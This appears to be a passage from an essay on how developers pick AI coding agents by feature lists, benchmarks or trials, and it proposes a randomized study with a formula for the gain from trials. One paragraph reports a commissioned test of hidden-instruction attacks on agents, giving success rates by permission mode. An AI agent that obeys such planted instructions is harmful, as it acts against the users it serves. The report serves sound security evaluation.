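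Some companies do run trials. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer describes a large financial technology firm that ran Copilot, Claude and Cursor on about 50 pull requests and scored roughly 450 of their review comments. At the travel company WeTravel, five engineers scored about 100 comments on five dimensions and found no AI reviewer that suited their code. The Canadian firm Wealthsimple spent two months selecting a review tool, but its technology chief decided to give all engineers Claude Code partly out of personal conviction, supported by usage data.

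The two scoring exercises measured the quality of the tools' comments, not whether engineers knew what the tools could do or had done. When surveyed about what would justify more autonomy, developers often ask for visibility and limits, but there is no evidence on how much either influences which tool they install.

### What feature lists and benchmarks do better

A developer can check 20 products for one essential control in less time than one careful trial takes. If her company requires that administrators be able to block pushes on every machine, she has no reason to install a product without that control, however clearly it displays everything else.

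A short trial is also a poor way to measure ability. Suppose one agent completes 80 per cent of tasks like hers and another completes 70 per cent. If she gives each agent five tasks, the weaker one will do at least as well as the stronger about half the time. A benchmark with hundreds of suitable tasks would show which is better far more reliably. She needs to know this because even an agent that shows its state perfectly clearly may be unable to fix her bug.

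Some questions about an agent's state need much less testing than others. If a harness follows a fixed rule for saved approvals, opening one new session shows whether the approval carries over. Repeated trials are more useful for learning how a classifier handles different requests, or how many of a user's colleagues can read the display correctly.

In the Trajectory Labs test of hidden instructions, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The test also covered Codex. According to Anthropic, 5.83 per cent of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded with auto-review on and 19.03 per cent with full access, or about 42 and 137 of 720 attempts in each setting. These results are some evidence in Claude Code's favour, especially since the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model.

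But Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before the results appeared. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser in the same way, without the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a customer might have. The scores don't help a user tell which permission mode is on.

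A buyer can combine these methods. She can use the feature list to rule out products that lack a required control, and benchmarks to rule out those too weak for the work. That should leave two or three for a trial.

### A study that would compare the methods

Nobody seems to have tested whether developers choose better coding agents by reading feature lists or by trying the agents out. Hamilton and Thompson's experiments come closest, but they measured which music players people preferred, not how well people understood them.

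Researchers could recruit 400 developers who have used neither of two products, A and B, and randomly assign them to four groups of 100. One group would spend 40 minutes with product pages, feature tables and benchmark scores. Another would spend the same time on scripted trials of both products. A third would divide the time between reading and trials. Everyone in these three groups would then choose a product and use it for two weeks on their own work. In the fourth group, the researchers would instead assign half the people to each product.

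By the second week, participants who had tried the products beforehand should have lost most of their head start. During that week, the researchers would interrupt sessions without warning and ask participants about the agent's permissions, inputs, triggers and history. They would check the answers against the harness's settings and logs, and record how much work the agent completed correctly.

The group without a choice would show whether one product is more legible than the other. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the average share of questions that its members answer correctly with each product. Let $t$ be the share of people who choose A after a trial, and $f$ the share who choose it after reading. The expected gain in correct answers from choosing by trial is

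$$G=(t-f)(a_A-a_B).$$

Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A after a trial and 40 per cent after reading, and users answer 70 per cent of questions correctly with A and 50 per cent with B. The trial then raises the share of correct answers by $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, or four percentage points. Even a method that changes many people's choices would therefore improve their understanding only slightly, unless the products differed a great deal. Groups of 100 would usually be enough to detect the difference between 40 and 60 per cent in choices, but detecting a four-point difference in correct answers could take many more participants.

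The equation assumes that a product is equally easy to understand for everyone who might choose it. But a trial could help each developer find the display she understands best, so the researchers should also compare the answers of the developers who made the choices. The researchers would need to keep each product on one version throughout, because if a default changed halfway through, some participants would be answering questions about a different tool from the one they chose.
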